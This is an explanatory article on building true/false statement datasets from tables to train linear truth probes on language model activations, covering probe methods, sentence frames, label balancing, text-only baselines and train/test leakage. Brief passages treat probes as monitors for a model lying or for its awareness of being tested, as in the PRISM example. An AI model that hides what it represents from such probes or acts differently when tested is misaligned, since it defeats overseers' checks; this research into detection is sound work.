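# Truth statements generated from tables for training language model probes

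## What is a truth probe, and why train one on table-built sentences?

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses numbers from inside a language model to predict whether the statement the model has just processed is true. Researchers build truth probes to find out whether a model represents a statement as true even when its output doesn't show it. Training a probe requires many statements already labeled true or false, and an easy way to get them is to have a program fill the blanks in a fixed sentence from a table of facts. The sentence with blanks, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", is called a sentence frame. The statement is true if the program fills in the right country and false otherwise. The resulting collection of statements is called a table-built dataset.

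Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained truth classifiers largely on statements generated from tables. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, made a cleaner set of statements, and researchers were still reusing the ones about cities three years later.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. Each layer updates every token's list using information from earlier tokens. The list for "bat" may at first reflect both the animal and the sport, then lose the animal meaning if "baseball"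 appears earlier in the text. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly examines Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. A sentence of eight tokens therefore produces 256 activations, and the researcher has to decide which to give the probe.

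Most truth probes read activations at the end of the statement, because information in these models flows only forward along the text. In "The city of Paris is in France.", the activation at the full stop can draw on the whole sentence, while the one at "Paris" cannot depend on "France". Marks and Tegmark checked where LLaMA-2-13B carries this information by asking it whether the statement that Chicago is in Canada was TRUE or FALSE. They then swapped in single activations from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, and measured how far each swap pushed the answer towards TRUE. The swaps made a difference at the city name, at the end of the statement, and at the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. They read the punctuation mark rather than the last word because activations at the last word sometimes grouped by the word itself. Statements ending in "China", for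 example, clustered together whether they were true or false.

A probe's accuracy also depends on which layer it reads. Azaria and Mitchell reasoned that early layers process low-level features of the text and that the last layer focuses on predicting the next token. Their classifier for the OPT-6.7b model did best at layer 20 of 32, where it classified 71% of statements correctly, compared with 64% at the last layer. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) likewise reports a peak in the middle layers across all its models and datasets.

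### How a linear probe works

The word "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). Alain and Bengio attached a simple classifier to each layer of an image-recognition network and trained it separately from the network, which stayed unchanged. A truth probe applies the same idea to a language model, with "true" and "false" as the labels.

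A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation and turns it into a probability:

p(true) = σ(w · (h − m)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, m is the average activation over the training statements, and w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The dot means "multiply the matching numbers and add up the results". If the sum is positive, the probability is above one half and the probe labels the statement true. The weights w also define a direction in the space of activations, called the truth direction. The further an activation lies along it, the higher the probability the probe gives that the statement is true.

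There are two usual ways to find w. Logistic regression searches for the weights that give the correct labels the highest probability. A difference-in-means probe needs no search. It subtracts the average false activation from the average true one and uses the result as w. (Marks and Tegmark call this "mass-mean" probing.)

The two can disagree. Suppose that an activation has only two numbers, that truth moves it 4 to the right, and that a second feature, say the size of the city, moves it 6 to the right and 6 up. Four statements, with the average already subtracted, then look like this:

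| Statement | Activation | Difference-in-means score | Logistic regression score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, small city | (−1, −3) | −4 | 2 |
| True, large city | (5, 3) | 20 | 2 |
| False, small city | (−5, −3) | −20 | −2 |
| False, large city | (1, 3) | 4 | −2 |

The true statements average (2, 0) and the false ones (−2, 0), so the difference in means is (4, 0). That arrow points exactly along truth. But it also picks up city size, and the probe mislabels the small true city and the large false one. Logistic regression settles on the direction (1, −1), along which city size cancels out, and gets all four right. (The table uses those weights as they stand; a longer fit would enlarge them without turning the arrow.)

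Accuracy, the share of statements that a probe labels correctly, is 50% for the difference-in-means probe and 100% for logistic regression. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. The difference-in-means probe ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75, against 1 for logistic regression. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. An AUROC near 0 means that the probe separates the two groups well but scores the false statements higher. Poulis and colleagues saw this with some probes trained on plain city statements and tested on statements with "not". If all the scores in a new dataset shift up or down together, this can lower accuracy but not AUROC, which depends only on the ranking.

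The same two probes can be run on a second dataset, where truth still moves an activation 4 to the right but the other feature moves it 6 straight up. The true statements sit at (2, 3) and (2, −3), and the false ones at (−2, 3) and (−2, −3). The difference-in-means probe labels all four correctly. Logistic regression drops to 50% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.75, because training had tilted its direction to cancel the other feature, which now moves activations in a different direction. A test of transfer runs a probe, without retraining, on a dataset other than the one it was trained on. Marks and Tegmark trained each probe on a random 80% of one dataset, tested it on the remaining 20%, and then ran it on all of every other dataset.

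The example favours difference in means more than real activations do. When testing on the training dataset itself, Marks and Tegmark add a correction that uses the spread of the data to tilt the boundary, much as logistic regression does. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, logistic regression was among the most accurate methods on held-out statements, and difference in means was somewhat less accurate.

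The usual reason for using a classifier as simple as a weighted sum is that a stronger one might compute the answer itself. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) notes that a probe that correctly predicts the answer to an addition problem may have recovered it from the model, or may have found the two operands in the activation and learned to add them. A weighted sum has little capacity for such computation. It cannot match a city to its country unless earlier layers have already combined the information about them. *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method by Belinkov (2021), records an opposing argument that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information an activation holds. That argument is reasonable if the goal is to measure what someone could extract, but a weak probe is better suited to truth probing because the goal is to find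 what the model has already computed.

### Why look inside the model

A model's output is a poor guide to what the model represents internally. Azaria and Mitchell point out that a model generates text one token at a time and cannot revise earlier tokens. After "Pluto is the", "smallest" is a likely next word because Pluto used to be the smallest planet, but it is then hard to complete the sentence truthfully, and the version of GPT-4 they tried completed it falsely. Many models also choose tokens partly at random. Still, they argue that a model that predicts text well should internally represent whether a sentence is false, because the text that follows false sentences differs from the text that follows true ones. For example, a correction is more likely after the claim that the sun orbits the Earth.

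*Inside-Out* (2025) uses the term "hidden knowledge" for facts that a model encodes but does not express. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) give an example in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*. They asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. The model always answered YES, but only half of the conclusions followed, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A linear probe on its activations reached an AUROC of 0.96 on logical structures absent from the probe's training data.

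Most of that verdict could still be recovered from the output. The gap between the model's scores for YES and NO ranked the conclusions at 0.89 without a probe, and moving the cut-off between the two answers raised accuracy to 81%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe scored only 0.008 higher than this gap. A claim that a probe has found something hidden therefore needs a comparison with the output probabilities as well as with the word the model prints.

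Other researchers use truth probes to check how training has changed a model. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on invented documents that asserted falsehoods, such as that cakes bake at 450°F, and ran a truth probe on the trained model. Except for the most outlandish claims, the probe mostly scored the planted falsehoods as true and the original facts as false. A persuasive instruction in the prompt, without any training, had a similar effect on the probe, but the model often abandoned those claims when a second model argued against them. A probe's scores can therefore change with the prompt and may not reflect how firmly the model maintains a claim when challenged. In *Social Priors* (2026), a truth direction fitted only on the original Qwen3-32B still separated true from false statements in 15 retrained versions, with AUROCs from 0.94 to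 1.00.

### What the training statements have to be like

A probe learns whatever separates the two labels in its training data. If the true statements were longer, for example, it could separate them by length. Belinkov notes that a probe's score depends on the probing dataset as much as on the model, and Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, adds that a raw score has no fixed meaning, since part of it may reflect information already in the input. That part can be large. In the logic experiment, a probe still scored 0.82 after Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, which left nothing for the conclusions to follow from. They had made most of the invalid conclusions by adding or removing a negation, and many of these sentences were implausible on their own.

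The labels also have to be certain. One of the datasets Marks and Tegmark used to test their probes contains claims that an earlier language model wrote and people labelled. It includes "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable", marked true. That is correct in botany but not in cooking, so a probe that disagrees with the label isn't clearly wrong.

The model's training text must also have contained the facts, and the model must be able to reproduce them. Azaria and Mitchell describe a model that placed Tiztoutine, a Moroccan town, in Niger. If a training set were full of such towns, the activations would not reliably reflect the correct labels, and the probe would fit noise or incidental patterns in the wording.

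Table-built sentences promise to meet all of these demands at once. The table supplies the labels, the researcher can keep to famous entries, and the frame holds length, grammar and subject nearly constant. Three of Marks and Tegmark's frames give statements like these:

| Sentence frame | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| The city of [city] is in [country]. | The city of Tokyo is in Japan. | The city of Baghdad is in China. |
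| The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'. | The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'. | The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'. |
| [Number] is larger than [number]. | Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four. | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. |

The statements are deliberately easy. The aim was to learn whether a model has a single representation of truth across topics and sentence structures, and harder statements would have made it hard to separate this from how much the model knows.

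The drawback is that all the sentences in a dataset look alike. A probe trained on the city statements is exposed to only one kind of fact in one wording, with the deciding word always in the same place. Fixed wording also doesn't control for features that vary with truth from row to row. For example, Tokyo and Japan form a true pair and often appear together in text, while Baghdad and China form a false pair and do not. Marks and Tegmark suggest that what looks like a representation of truth in some models may instead represent "close association" between two names. A probe for association and a probe for truth could score almost the same on the city statements, so high accuracy there would not show which of the two a probe had found.

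## How does a table become a set of true and false statements?

Azaria and Mitchell generated statements from a periodic table from PubChem, a public chemistry database, which lists each element's name, atomic number, symbol, standard state, group and one distinctive property. Hydrogen's atomic number is 1, so their program writes "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" and labels it true. To make a false statement, it takes the atomic number from another row picked at random, such as 34, and writes "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". If the other row has the same value, which is common for a property such as standard state, the program picks again until it finds a different one.

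The researchers produced 5,472 sentences this way, covering five of their six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals and companies. The other tables came from SimpleMaps, Wikipedia, National Geographic Kids and the Forbes list of the largest companies. They had no table for the sixth topic, scientific facts, so they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and the opposite of each. Two people checked the results, and the researchers dropped 48 facts whose label at least one checker questioned. That topic has 612 sentences.

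A value from hydrogen's own row makes the sentence true as long as the table is right, but a value from another row makes it false only if hydrogen has no other correct value. An element has only one atomic number, but many other properties can have several correct values. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) reprints a sentence from the animal topic that is labeled false: "The crocodile has a habitat of various." The correct entry is "freshwater", which "various" does not contradict. Building a better dataset is mostly a matter of choosing rows, frames and wrong values that avoid such cases.

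### Choosing the rows

Marks and Tegmark filtered their table before generating any statements. They took cities from GeoNames, a public database of place names, and kept those that had more than 500,000 inhabitants and were in a country on a hand-picked list of widely recognised ones. They removed all city-states and every city that shared its name with another listed city.

The population limit restricts the statements to facts a language model is likely to have learned. The rule about names helps prevent wrong labels. For example, India and Pakistan each have a city called Hyderabad, so a program working from the Indian row could label "The city of Hyderabad is in Pakistan" false. City-states would make some statements trivial, since "The city of Singapore is in Singapore" only repeats a word. A check for shared names works best on the full list of places, because a check of only cities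 above 500,000 would clear Birmingham in England despite the smaller Birmingham in the United States.

Filters like these can't settle disputed facts. Marks and Tegmark wanted their statements to be uncontroversial, but one of their examples of a true statement is "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine." Russia annexed the city in 2014, and most other countries still consider it Ukrainian. A model's training text probably contains both claims, so this label is less certain than the others in the set.

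For each remaining city, the program wrote one true and one false statement, making 748 pairs, or 1,496 statements. *Represented but misread* (2026) still uses them in that form. Because each city appears once with each label, knowing the city alone doesn't help predict whether a statement is true.

For the Spanish dataset, Marks and Tegmark started with a list of common words and their English translations. They gave half of the words the correct translation and the other half a random English word from the same list. Marks, who speaks Spanish, then read the statements and deleted those with ambiguous words or words with several good translations. Without this step, a word like "banco", which means both "bank" and "bench", could be paired with a correct translation but labeled false. The final set has 354 statements.

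Sometimes it is easier to change the sentence frame than the table. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes a dataset about inventors in which the same name could belong to several people. The statements therefore include the person's occupation, as in "The inventor Thomas Edison lived in the U.S."

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built 1,151,844 statements from Wikidata5M, a large collection of facts from the knowledge base Wikidata. That is too many to check by hand, so they relied on rules. They chose 38 relations, such as "was born in" and "is owned by", for which a subject nearly always has a single correct answer, and kept 37. They discarded facts in which the subject and the answer share a word. They also sampled subjects from every level of fame so that well-known names would not fill the dataset, whereas Marks and Tegmark kept only large cities.

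Rules also miss problems that a reader would notice. Two of the three randomly drawn sample pairs that Wu and Wei print have flaws. One statement labeled true is "Katheryn Elizabeth Hudson is married to Russell Edward Brand", but Hudson, the singer Katy Perry, and Brand divorced in 2012. Another is "The given name of Genichi Kawakami is Gen'ichi", where the subject's name reveals the answer. The filter for shared words presumably missed it because of the apostrophe. Three pairs are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that the quality of the labels depends on the table and the choice of relations.

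### Writing the sentence frame

A sentence template must produce a clear sentence for every row. It usually starts with the subject and ends with the value that determines whether the statement is true, followed by a full stop. A probe can read the activation for the whole statement at the full stop.

Some of Azaria and Mitchell's frames fit their tables badly and produce awkward true statements, such as "The llama has a diet of herbivore" and "Meta Platforms has headquarters in United States". The false versions have the same awkward grammar, so it doesn't reveal the label, but it makes the statements less like ordinary text. Another frame classifies a name as that of a city or a country. Servedio and colleagues dropped it when they rebuilt the dataset, because a frame with only two possible values may produce too many easy statements.

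Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, made three datasets from tables of cities, drugs and dictionary words. They used only statements that relate two things, such as a drug and a disease, because the truth of such a statement doesn't depend on context or on how several claims combine. They also added statements about invented places, drugs and words, which are neither true nor false. Their template for city statements begins with "The city of". According to *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), which reuses the datasets, the template omits these words when they would be redundant, to avoid phrases like "The city of Mexico City".

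### Choosing the wrong values

Each false statement pairs a city with a wrong country, and the rule for picking that country determines how often each country appears in false statements. Suppose a table lists ten cities, with four in China, three in India, two in Brazil and one in Kenya. The program writes one true and one false statement for each city.

The simplest rule is to pick the wrong country from the other three with equal probability. China appears in four true statements. Each of the six cities outside China has a one-in-three chance of getting China as its wrong country, which adds two false statements on average. So about 67% of the statements ending in "China" are true. Kenya appears in one true statement and, on average, in 9 × 1/3 = 3 false ones, so only 25% of the statements ending in "Kenya" are true. A probe could then do better than guessing by learning which country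 names tend to come with which label.

To prevent this, Marks and Tegmark picked wrong countries in proportion to how often they appear in the true statements. In the ten-city table, an Indian city can't have India as its wrong country, which leaves seven rows to choose from. Four of them are in China, so the chance of getting China is 4/7. For a Brazilian city it is 4/8 and for the Kenyan city 4/9. The expected number of false statements ending in "China" is therefore

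3 × 4/7 + 2 × 4/8 + 1 × 4/9 ≈ 3.16,

and the share of true ones falls to 4 / 7.16, or about 56%. For Kenya the same calculation gives 4 × 1/6 + 3 × 1/7 + 2 × 1/8 ≈ 1.35 false statements, and a share of about 43%.

A third option is to reshuffle the country column so that no city keeps its own country. Each country then appears in exactly as many false statements as true ones. The table compares the three rules on the invented data:

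| Last word | True statements | Share true, equal probability | Share true, weighted by frequency | Share true, reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4 | 67% | 56% | 50% |
| India | 3 | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| Brazil | 2 | 43% | 45% | 50% |
| Kenya | 1 | 25% | 43% | 50% |

Weighting leaves some imbalance because a Chinese city can never have China as its wrong country, and adding more countries to the table doesn't remove that imbalance. If China had 20% of the cities and forty other countries had 2% each, statements ending in "China" would be true 91% of the time if wrong countries were chosen with equal probability, and 55% of the time with weighting. A probe could therefore still learn something from the word "China".

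Azaria and Mitchell take the value from a random other row, which has the same effect as weighting values by how often they appear. A country that fills four rows is four times as likely to be chosen as a country that fills one.

If the program shuffled the ten-city table without restriction, an average of three cities would keep their own country, and those three true statements would be labeled false. A valid reshuffle is also impossible if one country fills more than half of the rows. If six of the ten cities were Chinese, only four of them could get a different country. This limit may explain why Wu and Wei dropped one of their 38 relations, where they could place false answers for only 758 of 1,657 subjects. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's datasets also use shuffling, according to *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*.

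None of these rules depends on how believable the wrong value is. The English column of the Spanish dataset contains both "to imagine" and "neighbor", so a random draw can pair a noun with a verb. Someone who recognises the Spanish word as a noun could then tell that the statement is false without knowing what the word means. Servedio and colleagues instead favour wrong values that are plausible to the language model.

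### Numbers, negations and combined statements

Marks and Tegmark expanded their city table, their word list and a list of numbers into eight datasets with 10,660 statements in total:

| Dataset | Sentence frame | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| cities | The city of [city] is in [country]. | 1,496 |
| neg_cities | The city of [city] is not in [country]. | 1,496 |
| sp_en_trans | The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'. | 354 |
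| neg_sp_en_trans | The Spanish word '[word]' does not mean '[English word]'. | 354 |
| larger_than | [Number] is larger than [number]. | 1,980 |
| smaller_than | [Number] is smaller than [number]. | 1,980 |
| cities_cities_conj | It is the case both that [statement] and that [statement]. | 1,500 |
| cities_cities_disj | It is the case either that [statement] or that [statement]. | 1,500 |

The number statements need no table of facts, because a program can compute the labels. The same is true of the sums that Poulis and colleagues use, such as "13+71=84". Marks and Tegmark used the number words from fifty-one to ninety-nine, excluding multiples of ten, which leaves 45 numbers. Pairing each number with each of the other 44 gives 45 × 44 = 1,980 ordered pairs. Exactly half of the statements are true, because swapping the two numbers turns a true statement into a false one. The labels aren't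 balanced for each number word, though. For example, every statement that begins with "Ninety-nine is larger than" is true.

The range is narrow to keep the plots readable. They show activations along the two directions in which the activations vary most. LLaMA-13B represents the size of a number along a direction, but on an uneven scale, with one and ten considerably farther apart than fifty and sixty. When the range went down to one, differences in size dominated the plots. Leaving out the multiples of ten has the side benefit of giving all the statements the same form, since every remaining number is a hyphenated pair of words, such as "eighty-one".

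Negated statements use the same table entries, with "not" added to the frame and the label reversed. "The city of Baghdad is in China" is false, so "The city of Baghdad is not in China" is true. Frames are opposite if they give the same table entries opposite truth values, as "is in" and "is not in" do, or "is larger than" and "is smaller than". Combining the cities and neg_cities datasets makes every pairing of a city and a country appear once in a true statement and once in a false one. A probe that detected only the association between Tokyo and Japan would classify only one of the two statements correctly.

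Combined statements are harder to balance. A "both" statement is true only if both of its parts are true. If each part were true half of the time, only a quarter of the "both" statements would be true. Marks and Tegmark could have discarded some of the false ones, but then the truth of one part would have helped to predict the truth of the other. They instead drew the two parts independently and changed the probability p that each one is true. Half of the "both" statements are true when

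p × p = 1/2, so p = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71.

An "either" statement is false only if both parts are false, so half of them are false when

(1 − p) × (1 − p) = 1/2, so p = 1 − 1/√2 ≈ 0.29.

This balances the labels and keeps the parts independent, but it doesn't force a probe to use both parts. A probe could use only the second part of a "both" statement and give the whole statement the same label. It would be right whenever that part is false (29% of the time), because the whole is then false too, and in 71% of the cases where that part is true. Its overall accuracy would be 0.29 + 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 79%, and the figure for "either" statements is the same. Accuracy well above 50% on these datasets is therefore weak evidence that a model has combined two facts, and a probe would have to exceed 79% to provide any.

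The "either" statements are also ambiguous. The calculation counts a statement as true when both parts are true, but in everyday English "either ... or" often means one and not both. Both parts are true in about 9% of these statements (roughly 129 of the 1,500), and their labels would be wrong under that reading.

Later datasets reuse this construction. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) applies the same probabilities to six topics, with 500 combined statements of each kind per topic. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* found that the "both" statements in an existing collection repeated the subject in full, while the "either" statements used a pronoun. The researchers replaced the pronouns with the full subject because the pronouns, rather than the logic, might otherwise have caused a difference in a probe's accuracy between the two kinds.

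### Scale and reproducibility

Once a frame exists, generating more statements takes almost no extra work. Wu and Wei wrote one frame for each of their 37 relations and got more than a million labelled statements. Probes on small models need many labelled statements. On a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters, a probe that reads every layer and every token needed only about 240 labels to get halfway from guessing to its best performance. On the version with half a billion parameters, it needed about 8,200, more than five times the size of the cities dataset. Because the million statements share only 37 wordings, Wu and Wei tested probes on whole relations left out of training, so that a probe could not succeed just by learning the relations and frames in its training data.

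A program can also change one thing at a time. One row of the city table can produce a plain statement, its negation and part of a combined statement, and the label of each follows from the same entry. People writing the statements by hand would probably vary other words as well, and each new version would need its own check.

Anyone with the table and the program can rebuild the dataset exactly if the program uses a fixed random seed, a starting number that makes it produce the same sequence of random choices on every run. Azaria and Mitchell's code didn't set one, so each run would pick different wrong values. Servedio and colleagues obtained the code and could run it, but they could not regenerate the original statements. Instead, they retrained the classifiers on the finished statements, which Azaria and Mitchell had released, and got average accuracies within 2.2 percentage points of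 the originals at every layer they tested. They also had to read the code to learn that the classifier used the activation at the last token, because Azaria and Mitchell's paper doesn't specify it.

Marks and Tegmark published their datasets with the code for extracting activations and training probes. A researcher who has the LLaMA model files can produce the activations for any of the datasets with a single command. This makes it easy to compare probes across studies on identical statements, but any flaw in those statements also carries over from one study to the next.

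## Can the labels be guessed from the wording alone?

A wording-only baseline is the accuracy of a classifier that is given the words and letters of a statement but none of the model's activations. Researchers train the classifier on the same labelled statements as the probe and test it on held-out statements. It has no information about geography or Spanish beyond what its training statements contain. If it still predicts the labels well, they can be guessed from the wording, and a probe with the same accuracy may have detected only the wording. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) therefore counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats both a text classifier and always choosing the more common label.

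*PRISM* (2026) applies this test to a published probe. Abdelnabi and Salem trained the probe on Qwen3-32B's activations to recognise sentences in which the model's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested, and reported 95.1% accuracy. A classifier that only counted words reached 96.5% on their data. The most predictive words were "test", "hypothetical" and "testing". The probe's accuracy is therefore not evidence that the model internally represents being tested, although it may do so.

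Labels for table-built statements should be harder to guess, because the sentence frame keeps most of the wording fixed. Garg measured how well a text classifier guesses the labels in the datasets that Marks and Tegmark used, and this holds for most of them. However, the classifier labels nearly all of the number comparisons correctly.

### Baselines for eleven datasets

Garg broke each statement into single words, pairs of neighbouring words, and runs of two to four characters. The fragments of "In Japan" include "Japan", "in Japan", "Ja" and "pan". Each fragment got a number that rose with how often it occurred in the statement and fell with how many other statements contained it, so the words of the frame got low numbers.

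Garg then trained a linear classifier, a small neural network and two versions of gradient boosting, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Garg compared them on training statements set aside from the rest, then scored the best one once on the test statements, which came from a random split. The linear classifier did best in the comparison on seven of the eleven datasets.

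| Dataset | Wording-only accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| cities | 0.46 | 0.40–0.52 |
| neg_cities | 0.45 | 0.39–0.50 |
| sp_en_trans | 0.65 | 0.52–0.76 |
| neg_sp_en_trans | 0.49 | 0.38–0.62 |
| larger_than | 0.99 | 0.97–1.00 |
| smaller_than | 0.97 | 0.96–0.99 |
| cities_cities_conj | 0.56 | 0.50–0.62 |
| cities_cities_disj | 0.53 | 0.48–0.59 |
| Company claims | 0.53 | 0.46–0.59 |
| CommonClaim | 0.62 | 0.59–0.65 |
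| CounterFact | 0.53 | 0.52–0.54 |

Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50, or 0.51 on the two Spanish datasets. The wording of the city statements doesn't help a text classifier predict their labels. Their baselines are slightly below 0.50, which could be due to chance or to the random split. If a city's true statement is in the training set, only its false one can be in the test set, so a classifier that has linked "Tokyo" with "true" gets the test statement wrong. With four-fifths of the statements in training, a classifier that relied entirely on the city's name would score only about 0.10. The actual score of 0.46 suggests that Garg's classifier learned very little from the city names.

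Luck may explain much of the apparent moderate leak in the Spanish statements, where the baseline scores 0.65. There are only 354 statements, so the test set is small and the interval extends nearly to chance level. The negated dataset contains the same word pairs with every label reversed. Any clue in the words should work equally well there with its meaning reversed, but the baseline scores 0.49 (0.56 for the linear classifier alone).

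The last three rows show that more varied wording doesn't guarantee a lower baseline. The company claims come from Azaria and Mitchell's tables and use several frames. CounterFact's 31,960 statements, such as "Olaus Rudbeck spoke the language Swedish", include a true and a false version of each fact. CommonClaim, the set of 4,450 model-written claims that includes the one about tomatoes, has the most natural sentences of the three and the highest baseline. The interval around that baseline is narrow, so chance doesn't explain the leak.

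Garg doesn't trace the source of the leak. One of the false claims begins "Contrary to popular belief", and phrases like this may occur more often with one label than the other. In CounterFact, nearly everything in a true statement also appears in its false counterpart. This pairing probably does more to keep the baseline low than plain wording does.

Without such pairing, the wording of natural text can reveal far more about the labels. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) examines benchmarks for detecting hallucinations, which are answers that a model has made up. In HaluEval, the faithful answers are mostly short names and the hallucinated ones are long sentences, so word count alone gives an AUROC of 0.970. On HaluBench, a broader benchmark, a text classifier that sees only the answer, without the passage it should be based on, reaches 0.842.

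### Why the number comparisons leak

A rule that adds two weights, one for each number word, labels all 1,980 statements correctly. The weight is the number itself if it comes first in the sentence and its negative if it comes second. The score for "[x] is larger than [y]" is then x − y, which is above zero exactly when the statement is true. For example, "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" scores 61 − 74 = −13, so the rule labels it false.

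A text classifier can learn suitable weights by counting labels, without any information about how large the numbers are. If k of the other 44 numbers are smaller than a given number, then k of the 44 statements that begin with that number are true, and 44 − k of the 44 statements that end with it are true. For sixty-one k is 9, and for seventy-four it is 21. For "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", the classifier can therefore add 9/44, the share of true statements among those that begin with sixty-one, to 23/44, the share among those that end with seventy-four. The sum is 32/44. A sum below 1 always means that the first number is smaller, so the statement is false. For the reversed statement, "Seventy-four is larger than sixty-one", the sum is 21/44 + 35/44 = 56/44, and the statement is true.

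A classifier that uses only the first number gets 76% accuracy by answering "true" if the number is in the upper half of the range and "false" if it is in the lower half.

The classifier's score also has to depend on which number comes first, and it can do so through weights on pairs of neighbouring words. If "seventy" has a weight of +70 and "than seventy" has −140, the total is +70 when seventy-something comes first and −70 when it comes second. Similarly, if "four" has a weight of −4 and "four is" has +8, the total for the units is +4 when the number ending in four comes first and −4 when it comes second.

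No set of weights for the individual names can score every true city statement above every false one. If every city and every country appeared equally often in true and false statements, any weights would give both groups the same average score. Marks and Tegmark's cities are balanced in this way, and their countries nearly so. The number sets cannot be balanced like this, because no number in the range is larger than ninety-nine.

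A linear probe can exploit the same rule. If the activation at the full stop encodes the two numbers or their sizes, a weighted sum can track which number is larger without using any representation of truth. Garg's classifier, trained on "larger than" statements, labelled every "smaller than" statement wrongly. A score of 99% on held-out statements from larger_than is therefore almost no evidence that a probe detects truth.

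### How much of the remaining gap a probe closes

A lead of five percentage points means more over a baseline of 0.94 than over one of 0.50, because less room is left. Garg therefore divides the lead by the room available:

share recovered = (probe − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

The ceiling is the best accuracy that anyone could reach from the full statement. Suppose a probe labels 97% of the held-out Spanish statements correctly and the ceiling is 1. With a baseline of 0.65, the share recovered is (0.97 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.91. The uncertainty in the baseline matters little here, since the ends of its interval give 0.94 and 0.88.

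The formula is unreliable on larger_than because the baseline accuracy is 0.99. A perfect probe would get a share of 1, although it beats the baseline by only one statement in a hundred. A probe with 98% accuracy would get (0.98 − 0.99) / (1 − 0.99) = −1. Garg had this problem with published probes that read a user's age, gender, education or economic status from a conversation, where the text baselines were between 0.92 and 0.98. A two-point lead over the baseline for gender became a share of 0.27, and a one-point shortfall for education became −0.24. When the baseline is this close to perfect accuracy, Garg compares the raw accuracies.

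Garg can't estimate the ceiling for the truth datasets, because nobody can learn where an unfamiliar city lies from a few hundred training statements, so Garg sets it to 1. If the real ceiling is lower, as it probably is for CommonClaim, whose labels are debatable, the formula understates the probe's share. The baseline is an estimate, and its errors tend to inflate the probe's share. A better text classifier might find clues that Garg's four classifiers missed, which would raise the baseline and lower the share. Garg therefore treats the result as approximate.

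A probe that only matches the baseline may still have found information the baseline lacks, because the two can be right about different statements. One way to check is to train a classifier on the text features and the activations together. Garg did a version of this with a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. The baseline was a record of which player had placed each disc, ignoring the later flips that change a disc's colour. Adding activations did not change a linear classifier's accuracy at labelling squares as black, white or empty, but it raised accuracy by 18 points when the classifier labelled discs as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent. So whether activations improve accuracy can depend on how the researcher defines the labels.

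### When the same city or number is in training and test

Each number word occurs in 88 of the 1,980 statements in larger_than. After a random split, almost every number in the test set also appears in the training set, often in the same pair with the order reversed. A classifier can therefore memorise something about each word during training and reuse it on the test set.

Researchers noticed this problem well before truth probes existed. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) cites a finding that classifiers could predict even random labels with high accuracy if the same words occurred in training and test. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) describes a similar problem in deciding whether one word names a category that includes another, as "animal" includes "dog". After seeing "dog", "cat"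 and "cow" paired with "animal", a classifier may accept any word paired with "animal". The remedy is to give the training and test sets separate vocabularies.

Two recent studies measured the effect on classifiers that use activations to predict whether a model's answer is correct. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, used a set of questions about scientists, with several questions per person. They compared a random split with one that kept all questions about a person on the same side. Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, collected ten answers to each question. If a random split puts 75% of the answers in training, the chance that a question ends up on both sides is

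1 − 0.75¹⁰ − 0.25¹⁰ ≈ 94%.

The table gives one result from each of the three studies that compared splits. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of accepted pairs that are correct with the share of correct pairs that the classifier finds.

| Study | Kept on one side | Random split | Separated split |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Improving Hypernymy Detection* | Each word | F1 0.75 | F1 0.64 |
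| Tong and colleagues, Llama | Each person | AUROC 0.90 | AUROC 0.77 |
| Sharma and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Each question | AUROC 0.81 | AUROC 0.68 |

These differences are large, and a reader could not guess them from random-split results alone. They also vary across the detectors and benchmarks that Sharma and colleagues tested, where the random split added between less than 1 and more than 13 points of AUROC. The result from Tong and colleagues is less exact than it looks, because their text gives 0.73 where their table gives 0.77, and they averaged repeated runs differently for the two splits.

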